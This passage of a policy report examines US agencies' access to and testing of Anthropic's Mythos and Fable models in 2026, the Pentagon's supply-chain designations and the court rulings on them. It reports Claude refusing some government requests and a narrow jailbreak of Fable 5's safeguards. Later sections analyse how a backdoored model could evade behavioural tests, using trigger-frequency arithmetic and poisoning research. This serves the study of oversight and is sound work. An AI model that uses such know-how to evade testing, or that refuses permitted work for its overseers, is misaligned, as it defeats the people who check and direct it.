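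The departments still disagreed about Anthropic as the deadline approached. In early September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said, "We trust Anthropic." A day later Michael replied on social media that the company was still a designated supply chain risk (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). He was relying on the section 4713 designation, because Lin had struck down the other one in August. Anthropic could therefore have a willing tester in the Commerce Department while the Pentagon, which employs many of the government's cyber specialists, was removing the last of the company's models.

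## Government access to Anthropic's Mythos models, April to July 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, while the Pentagon was still removing the company's older models. The following months are the best available test of whether a government can examine a model after excluding its developer, though the exclusion was by then only partial. Five days before the announcement, Judge Lin's injunction had freed civilian agencies from the President's order, but one of the Pentagon's two designations remained in force.

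### Why agencies wanted Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks, it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

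Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let them fix their software before attackers had similar models.

Government agencies also had reasons to want Mythos. Those that defend networks could use it to look for holes in their own systems, and intelligence agencies could do the same with other countries' systems. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, pointed out in Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026) that a flaw the United States exploits abroad may also exist in its own infrastructure.

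Both purposes involve using the model. Testing measures how much the model would help an attacker and how well its safeguards hold up. One session can serve both purposes, but an agency that scans its own code with Mythos learns more about the code than about the model.

### Who had access, and for what

Before the launch, Anthropic briefed senior officials on what the model could do in attack and defence. They included people from CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. Anthropic also offered to help the government evaluate the model, but Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* said it was unclear whether officials were accepting. A briefing can warn officials about a model, but it doesn't let them check the developer's findings.

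CAISI seems to have started testing the model within a week. Rajan's Reuters article, *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model*, relayed a Politico report of 14 April that CAISI was testing the model's hacking ability. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report. Politico also reported that staff on at least three congressional committees had held or requested briefings from the company. The injunction already stopped the Commerce Department from enforcing the President's ban, so CAISI did not need to get round it, although Politico described officials as quietly doing so.

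The evidence for later models is firmer because Anthropic named the agency and the subject of the tests, though this is the company's own account. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, Anthropic said that CAISI had tested the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. It also described nearly two years of work with the government on testing before release.

Other agencies asked the White House budget office whether they could use Mythos, and the office said it was looking into it. *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (Axios, 2026) cites one administration official who said Anthropic was making progress with the White House but not with the Pentagon. Another official accused the company of "fear tactics" but said the government had a responsibility to evaluate every model to see how far the technology had advanced. On 17 April, Amodei met the White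 House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and both sides called the meeting productive.

Two days later, two people told Axios that the NSA was already using Mythos Preview, and one of them said use of the model was spreading within the Pentagon. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 19 April noted that the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. The NSA may not have broken any rule, because the Pentagon's deadline for removing Anthropic's products was still months away. But an organisation that fears a supplier might sabotage its systems would not normally adopt that supplier's newest product while removing the old ones.

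Axios could not establish what the NSA was doing with the model. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the agency began with its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and later explored offensive operations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* summarises the same Financial Times report but describes the offensive use as already under way. TechRepublic says it is unclear whether the model has been used in live operations, and its account is safer to rely on.

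The Financial Times also reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to adapt the model. Such work would ordinarily require personnel clearances and a cleared employer. If the report is right, it suggests that Anthropic's clearances outlasted the February break. The engineers may also have seen how the model behaved on classified work, which Anthropic could not observe itself once Claude Gov was running.

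The public heard about one result of the NSA's work on June 11, when Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He named the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, as his source. A US official then gave the Associated Press a more modest account, which KIRO 7 published as *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run the exercise together through Project Glasswing, and that Mythos had identified some flaws within hours, though that didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

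The agencies used Mythos to test the government's networks. The test also showed officials how the model performed against real, secret systems, which no public benchmark could do. Nobody has said whether the agencies ran other models against the same networks. If they did not, they could not tell how much of the result was due to Mythos and how much to weak networks.

CISA waited much longer for access. On 21 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the agency had none, although banks and power companies look to it for advice on cyberattacks. The White House's national cyber director was then among the officials negotiating wider access for civilian agencies. On 10 June, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agency technology chiefs still had no clear direction from the White House on how to get or use Mythos.

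CISA got full access to Mythos Preview around that time, about nine weeks after the launch, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Washington Technology, 2026) describes talks about having CISA coordinate scans of other agencies' networks. By July, a CISA team was running Mythos on federal code to find flaws before foreign spies and criminals did, three people told Reuters, whose report is summarised in *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (Paganini, 2026).

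The dispute with Anthropic may not be the main reason for CISA's delay. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that the agency had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, and its acting director told Congress in April that he had fewer resources than he would like. Anthropic was also limiting access to the model. But staff cuts at CISA cannot explain why technology chiefs at other agencies were also waiting for guidance. The President had banned Anthropic's products in February, so officials had good reason to want written permission before adopting its newest model.

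| Body | Access | Testing or use | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Mythos Preview by mid-April; Fable 5's safeguards by June | Testing | Reuters could not confirm the April report; Anthropic confirmed the later tests |
| NSA | Mythos Preview by 19 April; Mythos 5 in June | Mostly use, including the exercise on classified networks | Unnamed officials and other sources; the agency declined to comment on the exercise |
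| CISA | Briefing before 7 April; Mythos Preview from about 10 June | Use | Unnamed sources; Paganini notes that the agency would not comment on the record |
| Congress | Briefings held or requested in April | Neither | Politico's report, which Reuters could not confirm |

### The order of 12 June

On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the expansion followed several weeks of close work with the company's partners and the US government. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted Glasswing partners.

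Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that before this release the company worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups to red-team Fable's safeguards. Together with Anthropic's own teams, they spent thousands of hours on this, and none found a "universal" jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic did not say how many of the hours were the government's.

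On 11 June, two days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, telephoned Bessent to say that the new models could be jailbroken, according to Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline*. At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether abroad or in the United States.

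Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic disobeyed. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. By its terms, the order therefore did not take Mythos Preview away from CISA, which had received it days earlier.

Lutnick relied on export controls, which normally restrict the sale of goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use novel. The Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely over the internet is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

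The same department houses CAISI, whose tests are voluntary. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House hearing in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the President's June executive order, which set up voluntary sharing of models before release (S&P Global, 2026). Developers therefore have a stronger reason to let the government test their models, but also a reason to be careful about what they tell the testers, since a weakness reported to one part of the department could lead another part to shut a model down.

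### Whether the evidence justified the order

Anthropic said on 12 June that Lutnick's letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the letter, also reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary (carried by News Times, 2026).

By then, Anthropic had read a report that it believed was behind the order. It later confirmed that the report came from researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify some software flaws. In one case, the model also demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tried the same tasks on less capable models. Several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same flaws, and all eight models that Anthropic named could reproduce the demonstration.

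That is the right comparison for judging how much danger this jailbreak added, because an attacker gains little from tricking Fable 5 into something that a freely available model will do anyway. However, Anthropic chose and ran the tests itself, and a jailbreak with harmless results can be an early sign of others with worse ones. The company did not claim that its safeguards were perfect, and it expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak. It objected that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, no leading developer could release anything.

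Administration officials gave more than one reason for the order. Some told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible, had released the models anyway, and had at first refused to act on Amazon's report. A person close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused. Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to honour the June executive order. Anthropic said that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, which would mean that the government reversed itself within three days. Neither side produced a document to support its version.

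The White House also had an older complaint, that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. The person close to Anthropic replied that the organisation was a global telecoms company, and that Anthropic had withdrawn the company's access without any threat of export controls. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) gives this Chinese access as the reason for the order. That reason fits one of the legal grounds Lutnick cited, the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the technology. But Anthropic worked closely with the government on a fix that changed Fable's safeguards, so the jailbreak was probably at least part of the reason.

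At the July hearing, Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the order. He said the department had based the order on its evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job. The department has not published any assessment from before 12 June.

Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, it is awkward for the department, because the original safeguards were in place when Lutnick sent the letter. But the researchers may have reached that view only afterwards, and even extraordinarily strong safeguards may not be enough for a particular model.

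Anthropic most likely knew about the jailbreak but not why the government thought it serious enough to justify the order. Officials complained that the company had at first dismissed Amazon's finding. If it did, it must have known about the finding before the order. No official quoted in these accounts said that the department had shared its own assessment with the company.

More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to withdraw the order. They wrote that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", so taking them away mainly hurt defenders. Anthropic would have welcomed that conclusion, but it maintains that Mythos 5 is better at this than any other model. If the experts are right, the government also loses less when it cannot use or examine Anthropic's models, because it can learn about the same dangers from competitors'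 models.

### The NSA's loss and the restoration

Although the order was about foreign nationals, some NSA analysts learned that they would lose access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. One source thought that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements. The Economist's defence editor cited a US official as saying that the NSA's red teams had lost Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. Their access therefore depended on a company programme that Anthropic had to restrict quickly.

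The Commerce Department, not the Pentagon's blacklist, caused this loss, apparently without meaning to. Kessler said that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the rules did not require sign-off from the State, Defense or Energy departments. If Lutnick's staff had asked the Pentagon, someone might have pointed out that part of the NSA was using the model.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of named organisations use Mythos 5 again, including more than 100 US companies and federal agencies according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he wrote of "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic, but left Fable 5 under restriction and kept the right to change the list at any time. Press accounts do not name the agencies, so it is unclear whether the list included the NSA's red teams.

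Four days later he withdrew the controls altogether. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post in which he cited his department's evaluation of the risks the models "now presented". Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public on 1 July, 19 days after switching it off. Newsday reported that Mythos 5 went only to US organisations the government had approved.

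Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupted harmless coding requests more often. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things, the filter's safety benefit is doubtful.

On 26 June OpenAI said that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would at first go only to government-approved customers, at the administration's request. OpenAI had a Pentagon contract and no quarrel with the White House, so Anthropic's bad relations with the government cannot fully explain the restrictions on it. A White House official told Axios that the order to Anthropic had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute. Still, OpenAI received a request before its model's general release, while Anthropic received an order with penalties after releasing Fable 5. Some of that difference may reflect Anthropic's poor standing with the government,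 and some may simply reflect the fact that Fable 5 was already public.

The episode ended with Anthropic promising the government more access than before. Officials would get earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Anthropic would also assign staff to work with government testers, contribute computing power for their research, and send them its threat reports before publication. It did not announce any promise from the government to share threat information in return, but it planned to join a federal clearinghouse for software flaws, which might give it some of that information.

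### What each side could not see

From April to July, the government knew much more about Mythos's hacking abilities than about its other dangers. Anthropic said it had worked on the June executive order with the offices of the national cyber director and the White House science adviser, the Treasury, Commerce (including CAISI), and "relevant national security agencies". That last phrase may include the NNSA, but none of the reporting on Mythos from those months describes testing the model for nuclear risks. If the NNSA had not resumed its work, officials could see the model find security flaws in their own networks without knowing what it would tell someone trying to build a nuclear weapon.

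The government's knowledge of the model was also scattered across agencies. CAISI had its test results, the NSA had seen the model running on classified networks, and CISA had only a briefing until June. CISA, the agency best placed to pass warnings on to hospitals and power companies, could not try the model itself for nine weeks.

Anthropic knew the model well, but after months of working with officials it still did not know which finding would make the government act. There was no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is, and after the shutdown Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes to use and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first measure,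 but the Commerce Department has not said how it would have scored the jailbreak. Anthropic also depended on officials to learn about results on classified networks, except for anything its engineers at the NSA saw themselves.

These events give only limited support to the idea that testing survives a political break because governments cannot ignore a sufficiently capable model. CAISI was reportedly at work within a week of the launch, and the White House opened talks with a company the President had banned seven weeks earlier. But the injunction had removed the legal obstacle for civilian agencies just before the launch, so their contact with Anthropic shows what happens when a court has suspended most of an exclusion. Only the NSA had access despite an exclusion still in force, its own department's blacklist, and it was mostly using the model rather than testing it.

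The less hopeful view is that access by exception comes late, reaches some agencies and not others, and can end in an afternoon. CISA's wait for access and the NSA's loss of it both support this view. Exclusion was not the only cause of either, since CISA was short of staff and the June order came from a department on working terms with Anthropic. But neither agency had a settled arrangement specifying who could use the model and what would happen to its access if the company's position changed. A normal procurement contract might have provided one, but it would not have kept Mythos 5 running at the NSA unless Anthropic could lawfully have left it on for American users alone.

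The evidence favours the less hopeful view, mainly because the agencies came back to use Mythos for work they had to do anyway, and learned about its dangers partly as a by-product. No agency has the same practical need for a model that might help an amateur make a nerve agent, so a gap in that kind of testing could last much longer before anyone noticed. The agencies' interest in Mythos may also be temporary. In June, Anthropic itself expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months. An agency that wanted a hacking tool could then get one without dealing with Anthropic.

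## The court dispute over testing and trust, March to September 2026

While NSA staff were trying out Mythos, the Pentagon's lawyers were in two courts defending its decision to exclude Anthropic, which made the model. Much of the argument was about testing. Anthropic said the Pentagon could test every model before using it, and the Pentagon replied that tests were not enough when it did not trust the maker. A court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in August, and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in September.

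### The Pentagon's case

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum on 2 March. He wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that the military would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that he at first mainly feared that Anthropic would switch Claude off, or change its behaviour, during a military operation. He repeated this concern in a declaration on 17 March, but in his next declaration, a week later, he wrote only about the risk from new versions of Claude. MLex's *US DoD pivot undermines supply chain risk designation, Anthropic says* reports the company's complaint that the Pentagon had "abandoned" part of its argument.

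The later argument is stronger. Nobody can inspect a large model and list everything it will do. Old models soon fall behind, so the military will want new versions. Each version is newly trained, so a good record with the last one is only partial evidence about the next. With a friendly supplier, the buyer's tests need only catch accidents. But the supplier controls the training, so a hostile one could build in behaviour designed to escape those tests.

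The Pentagon could also point to two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial model. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports in the court record that identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Neither incident involved sabotage. Anthropic worked promptly to fix the CDC's problem, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to how the military had used Claude. Still, an official planning the next operation might reasonably have wondered whether Claude would follow instructions.

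The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the Washington case. The institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter a critical technology can create an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. They said the company has no access to a deployed Claude model and cannot patch one as a software vendor would. The model stays fixed until Anthropic trains a complete replacement, which must also pass the cloud providers' and the Pentagon's tests. The testers give the model prompts that resemble its real work and compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses.

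The government did not dispute this account. Its lawyers offered no evidence that the tests would miss a vulnerability planted by Anthropic. The Pentagon had been auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious code and did not claim to have found any.

These facts rule out the remote off-switch that was originally feared. They are less conclusive about a poisoned replacement model, because behavioural tests show only how the model handled the prompts the testers chose.

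### The San Francisco ruling of 27 August

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the section 3252 designation was unlawful. The Pentagon had to justify it from the administrative record, the file of documents behind the decision. The court found that this record contained no discussion of the Pentagon's ability to test each model, or of why testing would be "insufficient to identify AI drift or hidden biases".

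That finding concerned the Pentagon's reasons, so Lin did not need to decide whether tests can catch every kind of sabotage. An agency that wants to exclude a supplier because tests are inadequate has to explain what the tests would miss. The Pentagon might have been able to do this with published research, but Michael's memorandum was its only analysis.

Lin also pointed out that the Pentagon controls when it deploys new models, so it could decline to install the next Claude if it distrusted the model. She therefore saw no emergency that could justify acting before Anthropic had a chance to respond.

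Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as covering covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The law also requires the defense secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and Lin found no sign that anyone had considered one. The Pentagon's rules assign the risk assessment to its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract.

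She concluded that the Pentagon's reasons were a pretext for punishing Anthropic's public criticism. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. A week before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, an odd demand to make of a company suspected of sabotage. The Pentagon could reply that a supplier that accepted its terms would have less reason to interfere. But in that case, signing a contract would have removed most of the risk without the Pentagon learning anything new about the model.

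Lin did not order the Pentagon to use Claude, and Anthropic had never asked for that. The company opened its brief in the Washington case by accepting that the Pentagon may choose its contractors.

### The Washington ruling of 25 September

The appeals court was reviewing the other designation, under section 4713, and in April had refused to suspend it while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

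The judges' questions at the May hearing showed how they would divide. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the concern that "the model is still unpredictable" and reports that Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen Henderson said, "I do not see any evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

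The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas, who wrote the opinion, found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude posed a risk covered by the law. He relied mainly on things Anthropic did openly. The company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and these restrictions had stopped government users more than once. The dispute over the overseas operation had then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

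Section 4713 defines supply chain risk more broadly than section 3252. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a trade group that had filed a brief for Anthropic, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, a developer manipulates a model simply by training it. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

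If an openly stated restriction counts as manipulation, a good test will find the restriction and so confirm the risk. Testing could clear the supplier only if the restriction had been removed.

The majority also responded to the argument that deployed models are fixed. It said that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a good reply to the idea that the military could keep one trusted version forever, but a weaker one to the argument about testing, because the Pentagon tests the new versions too. The Pentagon also continued for months to use versions it had already tested while it moved to other suppliers, which suggests that it was reasonably comfortable with them.

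The majority accepted that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to less drastic measures, which would have meant the delay and expense of examining each contractor's every use of Claude. This is the most practical part of the Pentagon's case, because Claude was inside other companies' products and investigating each one thoroughly would have taken a great deal of skilled work.

Henderson thought the majority had misread the statute. She argued that the verbs around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", show that Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". CCIA quotes her objection that, under the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands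 or risk the same designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

### How both rulings can stand

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the court required | A basis to suspect covert, hostile acts | Control over how the product works, whatever the motive |
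| Main point on testing or new versions | The record never explained why testing was insufficient | The Pentagon cannot rely forever on old versions |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, according to Bot Mutiny. Congress also gave the D.C. Circuit the sole power to review decisions under section 4713, so Lin could not have struck down that designation. The Pentagon needed only one valid designation to keep Claude out of its systems.

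The two courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that it had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, while the Washington majority found that it had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Lin's case also covered the President's order and Hegseth's public attack on the company. But the two designations came from the same dispute on the same day, and the two accounts of the motive are hard to reconcile.

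Lin and the majority also differed on whether Anthropic had been treated fairly. Lin held that it should have had notice before the designation. The majority thought the need for speed justified giving notice afterwards, and that the lack of prior notice had done no harm because Anthropic later put its case to the Pentagon and lost on 3 June.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government had appealed against Lin's preliminary injunction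 in April. WIRED expected the fight over both final rulings to last for years, according to Bot Mutiny.

### How a model can pass its tests and still misbehave

The rulings leave the technical question open. A hostile supplier could, in principle, train a model to behave normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then behave differently. Researchers call this a backdoor. A backdoor needs no outside connection, so Anthropic's evidence that the company could not reach a deployed model does not rule one out.

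If one random prompt in a million contains the trigger, testers who run 100,000 independent prompts have about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999999^100,000) of meeting it at least once. To raise that to 95%, they would need about three million prompts. They would also have to notice that something was wrong, which is difficult if the sabotage consists of slightly bad advice. A military that sent the model a million prompts a day would meet the trigger about once a day.

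However, testers can target their prompts. Michael said he feared that Claude would fail when the military crossed one of Anthropic's limits. The Pentagon knew those limits and could write thousands of test prompts that crossed them, so such a trigger should be among the easiest to find.

A trigger unrelated to the model's work is much harder to find by testing, because running more test prompts does not help if none of them contains the trigger. But Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or send anything to the deployed model, so it would have had to choose a trigger that would appear at the right moment on its own. That makes it difficult to sabotage a particular operation, though it would not prevent more general sabotage, such as poor performance on a whole class of tasks.

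Distrust of a developer is less of a problem when the government is testing its model for dangerous abilities. If testers get the model to produce a working attack, the attack is real whether or not they trust the company. Distrust weakens only the results that show no danger, because the developer might have trained the model to do badly on tests. The Pentagon's argument is therefore a reason to doubt such results for Anthropic's models, but a poor reason to stop testing them for dangerous abilities.

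### What research on planted behaviour has found

Recent research, some of it from Anthropic, supports the Pentagon's claim that planted behaviour can be hard to detect. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. They used a small research model and needed repeated attempts against the screen to succeed. A supplier could make such attempts in private against a copy of its own screen, but might not know exactly what the buyer's testers would look for.

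Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned data with little effect by itself can create a hidden backdoor once clean, contrasting data is added (*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, November 2026). Their models were also small. If the result holds for larger models, an inspector could examine a batch of data, train a model on it and find nothing wrong, even though the batch would create a backdoor in the full mixture.

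Both papers came out after the rulings, so neither court could consider them. They make the Pentagon's theory more plausible than it looked in Michael's memorandum. They are not evidence that Anthropic did or planned anything of the kind, and they do not show that a planted behaviour would survive the Pentagon's own tests of a finished model.

There is also evidence that auditors can succeed. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues gave four teams a model that had deliberately been given a hidden goal. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could only prompt the model and had no access to its internal parameters or training data, did not. Four teams and one model are a small sample, and the goal affected the model's behaviour widely, so a goal with a rare trigger would probably have been harder to find. Even so, the fourth team's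 failure is a reason for caution about tests that rely on prompts alone, as the Pentagon's did according to the court record.

### Whether the worry applies to every supplier

The government conceded in the San Francisco case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. Lin added that many of the military's software vendors could try to slip an unwanted function into an update. The difference was that the Pentagon said it had lost trust in Anthropic because of the company's conduct in the negotiations and the press.

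A buyer may reasonably consider a supplier's motives, as banks do with borrowers, but good motives are weak protection against some of the ways a model could go wrong, such as an outsider poisoning its training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that roughly the same small number of poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. The models they tested were much smaller than the leading ones, and the planted behaviour was harmless. Still, a supplier on excellent terms with the Pentagon could have a backdoor in its model without knowing it.

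The replacement contract is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's argument, because OpenAI keeps more control over its models in service than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. If the danger is a vendor's ability to change or withhold a model, OpenAI poses a greater danger. The Pentagon would have to answer that OpenAI is less likely to use that control against its customer because it accepted "all lawful purposes". That may be true, but it is a judgment about the company's future behaviour, which could change if its leaders are replaced or change their minds.

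Using several suppliers would help more. If two models from different companies disagree about a target, someone can investigate before acting. The Pentagon would not need to trust either company completely, as long as it thought the two models were unlikely to share the same hidden fault.

### What access to training records would add

Training records could include the training data, the instructions for the people who graded the model's answers, earlier versions of the model and a log of who changed what. With these, an auditor could look for the cause of a strange behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. If Claude refused a military task, for example, the records might show whether Anthropic had trained it to refuse that task or the refusal was a side effect of something else. The difference would matter a great deal under section 3252 as Lin read it, but much less under section 4713,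 where the majority held that motive was irrelevant.

The records alone would not settle the matter. Findings by Balcells Obeso and Clarke suggest that harmful data can pass a screen or look harmless in isolation. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues found that one model can pass a trait to another through data with no visible connection to that trait, if both started from the same base model. An auditor reading such data would find nothing suspicious and would need to know which model had produced it.

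A supplier willing to sabotage a model might also edit the records. Checking them by repeating a leading model's training would be extremely expensive. Inspectors stationed at the company during training would cost less and be harder to fool, but Anthropic would have to show its most valuable secrets to a customer that had called it a threat. The Pentagon would need experts able to follow the work, and would have to keep them there for each new version.

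## The government's testing programme, May to December 2026

The appeals court's ruling of 25 September let the Pentagon keep refusing to use Claude. It did not settle who in the government should test Claude and its competitors. Officials had argued about that since the spring, and by September they had given a leading role to the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon.

### The agreements of 5 May

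On 5 May CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before and after release. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in 2024, so CAISI now had agreements with five developers. A spokesperson said the two older partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Commerce Department therefore still had a working agreement to test Anthropic's technology nearly ten weeks after the President told agencies to stop using it.

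The new agreements resembled the old ones, including in their use of reduced-safeguard models and the TRAINS Taskforce. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the testing would take place in classified environments. NIST made the weaker claim that the agreements "support" such testing. A classified test also needs cleared staff and an approved computer system, which an agreement does not supply.

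CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, or about two a month since the first agreements, which is a lot for such a small office. According to CNN's Gold in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, CAISI has a staff of roughly 30 and a budget of less than $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has three times the staff.

CAISI had also recently changed directors. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, left after four days, reportedly under pressure, and Chris Fall replaced him. Axios did not say why Burns left, so his departure only hints that having worked at Anthropic had become a disadvantage.

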